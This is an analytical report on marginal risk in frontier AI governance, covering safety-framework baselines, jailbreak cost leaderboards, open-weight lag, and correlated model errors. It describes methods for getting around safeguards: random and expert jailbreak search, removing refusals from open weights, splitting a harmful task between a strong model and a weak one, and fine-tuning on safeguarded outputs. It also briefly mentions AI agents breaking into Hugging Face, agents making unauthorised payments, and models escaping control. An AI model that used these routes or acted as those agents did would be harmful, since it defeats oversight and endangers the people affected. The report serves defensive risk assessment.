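Kapoor and colleagues say their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It covers only deliberate misuse, leaves out risks that nobody has thought of, and doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks. It can identify a problem that several companies need to solve together, such as the spread of intimate images across platforms, but it can't get them to cooperate.

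### Choosing a baseline

Every marginal figure depends on which baseline the developer subtracts. In the example, suppose that 0.6% of attackers would succeed with the AI of 2023 and 1.2% with Larch's predecessor, and that all 1,000 attackers would use whatever AI the baseline includes.

| Baseline | Successes at baseline | Larch adds | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 15 | How much would attackers gain from AI altogether? |
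| The AI of 2023 | 6 | 14 | How far has the danger risen since a fixed date? |
| Larch's predecessor | 12 | 8 | Are the old safeguards still enough? |
| A competitor's current model | 15 | 5 | Will this release make more attacks succeed? |

Jide Alaga and Michael Chen's *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (also listed as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*) divides baselines into two kinds. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, for example by allowing only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which kind they used. A reader who saw "adds 14" in one company's report and "adds 5" in another's could therefore conclude that the second company's model was safer even though the two were equally dangerous.

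For a decision about one release, the competitor's model is the right baseline, provided the estimate counts only attackers who would have used it. But this baseline can't show whether the total risk is acceptable, because it rises whenever anyone releases something more dangerous. Using a fixed date as the baseline solves this problem but creates others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others continue with weaker safeguards. It also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, for instance, evaluators comparing today's attackers with those of 2023 would wrongly attribute some of the difference to AI.

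Developers can avoid having to choose by publishing two figures, one against a fixed date and one against what is available now.

It is harder to decide whether to count models that competitors haven't released yet. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months, Larch only brings the danger forward, and it adds two or three successes rather than 5 a year. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that this reasoning could make each company reckless partly because it expects the others to be. Two developers could each justify a release by citing the other's plans, even if neither would have released first. A cautious developer should count only models that are already out.

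### Competitors in company policies

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published a safety framework, a policy on how they will handle severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most detailed conditions. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities but without safeguards comparable to its own, it may lower its requirements for that type of risk. It may do so only if it judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

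When OpenAI's internal advisory group makes ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework doesn't attach the same conditions to this, so a competitor's weak safeguards could affect a decision without a public announcement.

OpenAI may have changed these rules since. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting it.

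Under Meta's framework, published in February 2025, a model reaches the "critical" level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Taken literally, this test is very hard to meet. In the example, 15 attacks succeed without Larch, so Larch doesn't uniquely enable them, even though it adds 5 or 11 more. If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither would count as critical, because the scenario could occur with either one. Williams and colleagues say it's unclear how Meta applies the test in practice, so the framework may be stricter than its wording suggests.

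Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, but it can still adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities are no different from those of public models with weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes the September version as a step backwards because it lets the company justify deploying a model by its risk relative to competitors. Microsoft compares its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compares its own with public research and existing tools such as internet search, and doesn't say whether those tools include other companies' models.

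### Anthropic's change of starting point

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as another developer acting so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024, it broadened this exception to say that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

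In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments were slow to regulate. And a single company couldn't achieve some of the strongest protections on its own, including security against the most capable state hackers.

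Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say the new policy changes the starting point for future safeguards. The old policy started with strong ones, which Anthropic could lower if competitors didn't match them. The new policy starts with weaker ones, which Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the protections already in place but dropped language implying that it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

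Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, has rules for using marginal risk, which apply if Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small. Anthropic must then publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

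In two cases, the policy also commits Anthropic to delaying a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors can make such an argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither commitment applies when a careless competitor is close behind, although the pressure to go ahead is greatest then. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but doesn't promise to do so.

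Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't keep. They also point out that the old escape clause gave Anthropic a reason to argue that its contribution was small, even when it wasn't. The new rules don't remove that incentive, but they do require Anthropic to make the argument publicly. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

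Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, so anyone citing one of its clauses should give the version number.

### When a competitor's weak safeguards matter

The companies' argument is strongest for deliberate misuse. If a competitor already offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, and every attacker knows about it, keeping Larch's safeguards prevents no attacks, but the safeguards still cost money and turn away legitimate users. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. If only careful developers pay such costs, they may fall behind careless ones and lose influence over how the technology develops.

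The argument fails for accidents. An attacker looks for the least protected model, but someone in distress who talks to a companion app isn't looking for harmful advice. Say Larch has 10 million users and, with its safeguards, one user in 100,000 comes to serious harm each year, or 100 people. A rival has weaker safeguards, and five in 100,000 of its users come to serious harm. If Larch's developer copied those safeguards, 500 Larch users would be harmed each year, 400 more than before, and the rival's users would be no safer.

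It also fails for most risks from misbehaving agents. A competitor's failure to watch its agents doesn't make Larch less likely to sabotage the company that runs it. If each of two developers has an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might interact and make one another more dangerous, so that figure could be too low.

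For misuse risks, GovAI's other objections limit the practice but don't rule it out. One is that companies can't easily verify a competitor's capabilities or safeguards. A developer might overestimate a rival's model because of an exaggerated launch announcement, or underestimate its protections because the rival keeps some of them secret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it wasn't even sure whether its own model had crossed the company's threshold.

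This problem is serious for comparisons with closed models, but much less so for open-weight ones. Larch's developer can download a rival's weights, remove the refusals and measure what the model can do without them, and it knows that no classifier on a company server protects those weights. If OpenAI takes "rigorously confirm" seriously, its clause should mostly apply to open-weight models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to draw a similar line. Williams and colleagues read it as permitting comparisons with open models for security measures, but find it unclear about comparisons for other safety measures.

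Attackers must also know about the more dangerous model and be able to switch to it. In the worked example, this is the difference between 5 and 11. Williams and colleagues think switching is easy in most cases, but note that moving from a closed model to an open one can be difficult because the user may need expensive hardware and the skill to run the model. Larch's developer can account for this by lowering s, and should set it particularly low if Larch is the app that everyone already has on their phone.

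The objection about complementary models is harder to quantify. If attackers who used Larch together with the substitute succeeded 3% of the time, 30 would succeed, and Larch would add 15 instead of 5. There is some evidence that combining models helps attackers, so a developer that wants to rely on a substitute can't claim that lowering its safeguards adds nothing until it has tested the two models together.

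Courts may not accept the companies' reasoning even where the arithmetic is correct. Williams and colleagues draw an analogy to a worker who develops cancer after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine's operator could say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the operators liable.

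The same problem makes marginal figures misleading when several developers' models are dangerous. If two unprotected models each give attackers a 2% chance of success, withdrawing only one prevents nothing because attackers can use the other, so each has a marginal risk of zero. Withdrawing both would cut the successes from 20 to 5. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept because it can be used to justify unacceptable risks. It argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the total risk should be no less than a third to a tenth.

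When individual risks are small, removing one developer reduces the total risk by about that developer's own risk. Three developers who each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe together create a 2.97% risk, and removing one would reduce it by 0.98 percentage points, or about a third. If each had an 80% chance, the total would be 99.2%, and removing one would reduce it by only 3.2 points. Holding a developer's own risk fixed, its marginal risk can therefore look smallest when the other developers are most reckless. The 3.2-point figure correctly predicts the effect of one developer stopping, but it would be a bad reason for a government to let all three continue.

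### Small increases that add up

Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each model adds 5 successful attacks a year compared with the best one before it. The total rises from 15 to 40. If every developer had a rule against adding more than 6, all five releases would pass, even though attackers would end up succeeding eight times as often as they would with no AI.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and GovAI compares it to a frog in slowly heating water. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the danger partly to developers using different and shifting baselines, which can hide a rise in total risk. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

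Standards can also fall suddenly. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer stops OpenAI from matching the worst safeguards on the market, but it doesn't set a minimum. If a new company arrives with even weaker safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own again and still keep the promise.

Because the increases from successive releases add up, comparison with competitors can't be the only test of whether a release is acceptable, even if every company measures its own contribution perfectly. Developers still need the comparison to know whether their restraint would prevent any attacks, but the test should also include a limit on the total. If society would accept at most 25 successful attacks a year, the third release would fail because it would bring the total to 30.

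The third developer could fairly complain that its model adds no more risk than the two before it, and it might have the best safeguards of the five. Dividing a limited amount of risk among developers is a political decision, and no company can enforce the result on its competitors. Anthropic's policy at least requires the company to estimate, in its risk reports, the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when this is significant even if its own contribution is small. The policy doesn't set a level of total risk at which Anthropic would stop.

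### Scrutiny based on the closed frontier

Tse and colleagues decide how thoroughly to examine an open-weight model by comparing it with the closed frontier, meaning the most capable models whose weights aren't public:

| Open-weight model | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| More capable than the closed frontier | The most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release |
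| About equal to it | Standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified evaluation, with the community and industry governing themselves |

Developers can apply the rule with ordinary capability tests, and it spares small projects from audits they couldn't afford. It also directs the most attention to models that would give people abilities they can't get anywhere else.

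But closed models are often poor substitutes for open-weight models for attackers, because their providers run safeguards. Suppose the best closed model would give attackers a 2% chance of success if its classifiers didn't block them, while the best open-weight model gives them 1.5%. If Larch's developer then publishes weights that only match the closed model's capabilities, Larch gets the middle level of scrutiny. Yet its release would raise attackers' chance of success from 1.5% to 2%, because no classifier would block them, and the developer couldn't recall the weights.

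The standard also shifts as closed models improve. Under the rule proposed by Tse and colleagues, an open-weight model of the same ability then falls further below the frontier and needs less scrutiny, even if it could still help someone culture a pathogen. They partly correct for this with "red lines", outcomes they consider unacceptable whatever other models can do, and they advise developers to review periodically whether small increases have added up. A developer using their rule should check the red lines first, then compare Larch with both the best open-weight model and the closed frontier, and apply the stricter of the two resulting levels of scrutiny.

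## Testing many models as one ecosystem

Comparing Larch with its best rival covers only two models. Someone whom Larch refuses may be able to get the same help from a third model for less than $60. And if a dozen models would all misread the same patient's scan, a hospital gains nothing by using one to check another. Testing Larch more thoroughly would reveal neither problem, because both depend on what the other models do.

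### The cheapest way in

Suppose an attacker can reach n systems that are all capable enough for the job, and system i costs c_i to jailbreak. The attacker needs only one of them, so the price that matters is

min(c_1, c_2, ..., c_n)

Making any other system harder to break leaves that price unchanged.

FAR.AI estimated these prices for four companies' systems in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used each company's API to test Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

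The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests from a domain, then on 24 others, and finally on the domain's full set of 72. A combination had to work on half the requests to pass each of the first two rounds. If it worked on at least 75% of the full set, they counted it as a universal jailbreak.

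| System | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,000 |

Among these four, the price for an attacker who knew which system was cheapest to attack was $58. It would have risen to $278 if SpaceXAI had matched the best safeguards, and to over $14,000 if Google DeepMind had matched them too. Anthropic and OpenAI could have doubled the strength of their safeguards without changing the price. FAR.AI therefore also published a minimum standard, built from defences that several developers already use. A common minimum does more for the ecosystem than another improvement to the best system, though nobody can enforce it on weights that people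 have already downloaded.

The dollar figures are best read as a ranking. They assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, and they depend heavily on the attacker's skill. The expert's combinations jailbroke Grok 4.5 77% of the time, compared with 6.3% for random ones. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, but it could be zero, and then random searching would never find a jailbreak.

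The scoring was also stricter than the 75% threshold suggests. Three automated judges decided whether each attack had worked. Checked against human labels on 600 examples, they wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that truly worked on a share x of the requests would score

0.764x + 0.023(1 − x)

and x would have to be about 98% for the score to reach 75%. In biology the judges missed about a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average and fail to count. The errors can't be that even, because ten combinations did pass in biology against the older Grok 4.3. But the expert's combinations produced no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and this is weaker evidence of an improvement than it looks.

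FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information in every domain. The full report makes the weaker claim that $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that reaches the threshold in at least one domain.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which are expensive but work best against strong defences. Their results therefore probably overstate the robustness of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the most. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. An attacker with a budget of B dollars would want the most capable system whose cost to break, c_i, is at most B. FAR.AI measured only the cost, so the cheapest system to break could also be the least useful.

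All four systems were closed, so the comparison doesn't cover open-weight models, which may set the real minimum. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, attacked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI. It refused every harmful request made plainly, but simple attacks then succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every domain. One was a jailbreak already published for the previous DeepSeek model. DeepSeek can still fix its own service, but not the copies of the model that other people have downloaded.

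### Newer comparisons

Companies have since replaced most of the systems that FAR.AI tested. Other groups have newer results for many more models, though their tests measure different things. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, covers 54 models' safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance with Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

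In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to 11.4% for the easiest. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 14% chance of breaking the hardest model at least once and a 99.8% chance of breaking the easiest. These results and FAR.AI's can't be converted into each other, because a success in the contest yields one bad answer, while FAR.AI priced a method that works on most requests in a domain.

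A ranking by refusals alone would put a model that refuses everything at the top. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) avoids this by also counting how often models answer harmless requests. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common attacks.

All of these results need test dates, because providers change their systems without renaming them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of the same biology prompts on models from ten developers between October 6 and November 5. Most scores stayed flat, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. If that model had been tested a week later than its rivals, the difference between them would have come mostly from the test dates. FAR.AI tested the four systems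 in two separate weeks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks ahead of the other three.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Safeguards on closed systems keep a capability from attackers only until someone publishes a model's weights with the same capability. Researchers can measure this delay by choosing a test score and comparing the dates when a closed model and an open-weight model first reached it. Using this method, *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1.

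Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several of the research group's estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, including *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives another estimate, and the newest is in AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

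| Estimate | Published | Ability compared | Lag of the leading open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the tests and models differ from row to row. UK AISI did find that the lag shrank on its own tests, where the open-weight models of early to mid-2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. The lag also depends on which open-weight model is measured. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

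An open-weight model can be further behind closed models in one subject than in another. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, examined GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026. It found the model's overall ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, but its cybersecurity ability similar to that of one from February 2026. Epoch AI instead estimates that open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity than in general. A tester worried about pathogens can't safely use either estimate, and UK AISI warns against extending its own result to other abilities.

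Luck also affects the dates. The first model to cross a threshold has often scored a little higher than it would on a second try. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models get more chances to cross early by luck, and the lag looks longer than it is.

All these estimates measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open ones. A government also needs to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed one, and the two times differ if progress is uneven. UK AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity capability since it began testing when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, and it says its figure of 4 to 7 months doesn't predict how soon open models will make the same jumps.

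UK AISI treats the time open-weight models take to catch up as time for defenders to prepare. If these models catch up in four to seven months and a hospital needs nine months to replace a vulnerable system, the hospital is exposed for two to five months to attackers whom no provider can monitor or ban.

A lower price can make up for some of the lag. In UK AISI's tests, one run of a long attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as about 71 DeepSeek runs. UK AISI gave the models equal numbers of tokens, but a comparison at equal cost would be closer to the choice an attacker faces. The extra runs are little help, though, if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

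### Copies with the refusals removed

Many people who want an unrestricted model don't have to modify one themselves, because someone has already posted one. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) analysed 8,608 repositories of open-weight models whose safety training people had weakened or removed. In a test of 20 representative ones, the modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models.

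That count is more than a year old, and the number is probably higher now. It may also count a modified model more than once, since the same model can appear in several repositories in different compressed forms. Developers can't supply a better figure because, as Tse and colleagues point out, they can't observe or trace what happens to their weights after release. Sites that host models could produce a better figure by grouping near-identical files and adding up their downloads, but they would miss copies that people share privately.

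The number of copies hardly matters for planned misuse, because an attacker needs only one. The count is more useful for estimating casual exposure, such as the chance that a teenager looking for a role-playing chatbot ends up with a model that will discuss anything.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and it limited access to the model. In response, AISLE, a company that uses AI to find software flaws, cut out the relevant pieces of code and gave them to small, cheap open-weight models, which recognised many of the same flaws. If small models could already do what Mythos Preview did, limiting access to it would protect very little. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) compiles the public evidence on the model's cybersecurity abilities.

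AISLE's result shows that small models can recognise such a flaw when given the code that contains it. But choosing which code to give them is a large part of the work. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of them seriously flawed, and a small model recognises 80% of flawed functions but also wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If the model is tested on only the five flawed functions, it finds four, which looks excellent. It finds the same four when run on the whole program, but also raises about 1,000 false alarms. Checking those at an hour each would take an expert about six months.

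A full attack also has many steps, and small differences at each step compound. On a single step, a model that succeeds 99% of the time looks almost equal to one that succeeds 95% of the time. Over 32 steps without retries, the first would complete the attack about 72% of the time (0.99^32) and the second about 19% (0.95^32).

On UK AISI's 70 short, separate cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, getting only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro dropped further between the two tests. It matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but in the simulation it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't a leading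 model in cybersecurity.

UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. A better scaffold might fix the second problem, which is the strongest point in favor of AISLE's view that the system around a model matters more than the model. If AISLE is right, a skilled group could get much more from cheap models than tests with a standard scaffold suggest, and would have closer substitutes for Mythos Preview than a beginner would.

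Sometimes an attacker only needs a model to do an isolated task. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix shows where the flaw was, so the attacker doesn't have to search the whole program. An open-weight model can therefore be a good substitute for attacking flaws that the maker has just revealed, though it may be a poor one for finding unknown flaws.

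Testers could settle the dispute as it applies to unknown flaws by giving each model the whole program and the same budget, and letting each side build its own scaffold. They would then count the confirmed flaws, false alarms and hours of human help.

### Two safe models, one harmful result

Larch might be safe because it refuses harmful requests, and a small open-weight model because it isn't capable enough. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, 2024) showed that someone can combine models like these to do what neither would do alone. Difficult tasks often have innocent-looking parts that the strong model will help with and harmful parts that are easy enough for the weak one. For several kinds of misuse, including hacking scripts and manipulative posts, pairs of models succeeded much more often than either model alone. The misuse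 needed no jailbreak, and the strong model never had to produce a harmful answer.

Testers can measure the effect by giving people or agents the same harmful task with model A, with model B, and with both:

gain from combining = S(A and B) − max(S(A), S(B))

If Larch alone succeeds 2% of the time, the small model 5%, and the pair 40%, the pair gains 35 percentage points over the better model alone. Testers should also try the small model with a search engine or a textbook instead of Larch. If that succeeds 30% of the time, most of the gain came from having any good source of innocent information, and Larch added only 10 points.

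Later, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight models on harmless answers from well-protected frontier models in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. In a test on dangerous chemistry, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted frontier model. A classifier that looks for harmful answers is not designed to block harmless ones. Attackers no longer need the protected model once training is finished, so closing their account then would not stop them from using the open-weight model.

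Evaluators can't test every combination of models, since the 54 in Gray Swan's safeguard tests would make 1,431 pairs and 24,804 groups of three. A sensible start is to pair the most capable protected systems with the most capable open-weight models, because combining them could add the most to what each can do alone.

Defenders can combine models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A test that gives attackers every available tool should therefore give defenders the same range of tools.

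### When every model fails the same person

Separate models can miss the same cases, just as two layers of safeguards can. Three models might each fail in 10% of cases. All three would then fail in 0.1% of cases if their failures were independent, and in 10% if the models were identical. Testing each model separately would show 90% accuracy either way.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues used 11 datasets to study commercial systems that classified text, images and speech. They found that some people got a wrong result from every available system. When one system improved, this mostly helped people whom another system had already classified correctly. Average accuracy could therefore rise with little change for the people every system misclassified.

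Today's language models also share errors, as those older systems did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But large, accurate models also shared many errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

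A hospital that buys a second assistant to check the first may therefore get less protection than it would expect from the vendors' accuracy figures, and choosing the two most accurate products could increase the overlap in their errors. Kim and colleagues also studied the screening of job applications, where shared errors can shut the same person out of many jobs. If ten employers each rejected half of all applicants independently, about one applicant in 1,000 would be rejected by all ten. If the employers all used the same model in the same way, half of the applicants would be rejected by all ten.

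Safety tests can have the same problem, since many use one language model to judge another. A judge that shares the tested model's blind spots will tend to miss that model's mistakes.

Some overlap in models' failures arises just because certain cases are hard. Suppose half of all scans are easy and no model ever misreads them, while each model independently misreads 20% of the rest. Each model fails in 10% of cases overall, but all three fail together in 0.4%, four times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all scans. This happens even if the models share no training data or components. Buying models with different origins helps if a shared component causes the overlap, but does little if the scans are blurred. Comparing models with people can help to separate these causes. In skin images, Toups and colleagues found racial disparities in the models' shared failures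 that didn't appear in human judgements, so the difficulty of the images can't easily explain the disparities.

Tse and colleagues expect such failures to spread when many products depend on a few open-weight models. A provider can fix a flaw for all its API customers at once, but a fix to a downloaded model reaches only the users who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues describe how failures could spread this way but don't measure how often they do.

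The same approach works for safeguards. In FAR.AI's random search of 1,000 combinations, 6.3% beat Grok 4.5 and 1.8% beat Gemini 3.1 Pro. If those successes were independent, about one combination would beat both. If ten did, that would suggest the two systems share a weakness, and other developers would have good reason to try those ten on their own systems first.

### Who can test the ecosystem, and who answers for it

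Anyone with a budget and API access can compare safeguards or look for shared errors, as FAR.AI and Gray Swan have done. But providers can close testers' accounts, so large tests of dangerous requests are easier with the providers' permission. Government institutes are better placed to do the most sensitive work, but their remit may leave gaps. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models for cybersecurity risk so far doesn't cover open models.

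All of them lack data on how people move between models. Each provider sees the requests it blocks, but not whether the same person later got an answer elsewhere. If someone splits a task between Larch and a model on their own computer, Larch's developer sees only the harmless part, and no provider sees the rest. Providers could give coded account identifiers to an independent body, which could count how many customers banned by one provider sign up with another. This would raise serious privacy questions, and it would miss everyone who had switched to a downloaded model.

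Testing an ecosystem can also reveal a harm for which no single developer is clearly responsible. If Larch's harmless answers and a weak open-weight model together produce a hacking tool, Larch's developer can show that every answer was harmless, and the other developer can show that its model couldn't have done the job alone. A regulator whose rules apply to one model at a time would struggle to say which developer should change what.

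This kind of testing also misses faults in a single product. FAR.AI tested the four models by sending chat requests through an API, so its results would have been the same whether or not a coding assistant built on one of them had access to its customers' passwords. It found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's system in the same month that OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, an attack that did not require a customer to jailbreak anything.

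## Checking whether a safety report's evidence matches its claims

Readers of a safety report usually can't rerun its tests, but they can check in five steps whether the testers examined the same thing that the conclusion is about:

1. Find the claim and write it as one sentence, with the harm and who or what would cause it.
2. Identify exactly what the testers ran: the version of the weights, the safeguards that were on, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the testers' access and the date.
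3. Compare that configuration with what the developer released.
4. Name the assumption that has to hold for the result to carry over.
5. Ask what evidence would show that the assumption is false, and whether anyone has looked for it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is good to practise on because OpenAI states for many tests whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI published the card on September 3 and revised it several times that month. The company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so these results describe an older model.

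### Applying the steps

One claim in the card's summary is that Astra is "better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This claim is not about a specific harm, so a reader might narrow it to "Astra is less likely than Sol to take actions its user would object to while coding", then use the three-part rule to decide what to include in a test of it. The reader should also write down the reason behind a conclusion. For example, METR based its "low" rating of Anthropic's models mainly on the models' limited capabilities.

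Refusals show why the exact configuration matters. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on practical problems in creating biological threats, and treats a score of 80% as a warning level. Astra got 38 right and refused or didn't fully answer 16 others. Counting those 16 as wrong gives 63%. Leaving them out, as SecureBio does in its own tests of Astra, would give 86%, and counting them as right, as OpenAI does to be cautious, gives 90%. Only the first method puts Astra below the warning level.

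Test results are useful for comparison with the release when they come from the settings that customers get. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments. These occurred in 18.8% of cases with Sol and 3.4% with Astra, so Sol's rate was 5.5 times as high. With the default instructions, which tell the model when to ask for approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, and Sol's was only 2.7 times as high.

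The release can also change after the card comes out. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and revised it two days later because it had changed a safeguard on frontier AI development. According to the changelog in *Claude Fable 5*, the revised safeguard passes requests to an Opus model.

Developers often leave readers to work out the connecting assumption. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published outline of a safety case that claims an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the two. If a model fails 50 hacking tasks, for example, this supports the claim only if the tasks resemble real attacks, the testers elicited the model's full ability, and attackers won't have better tools than the testers had.

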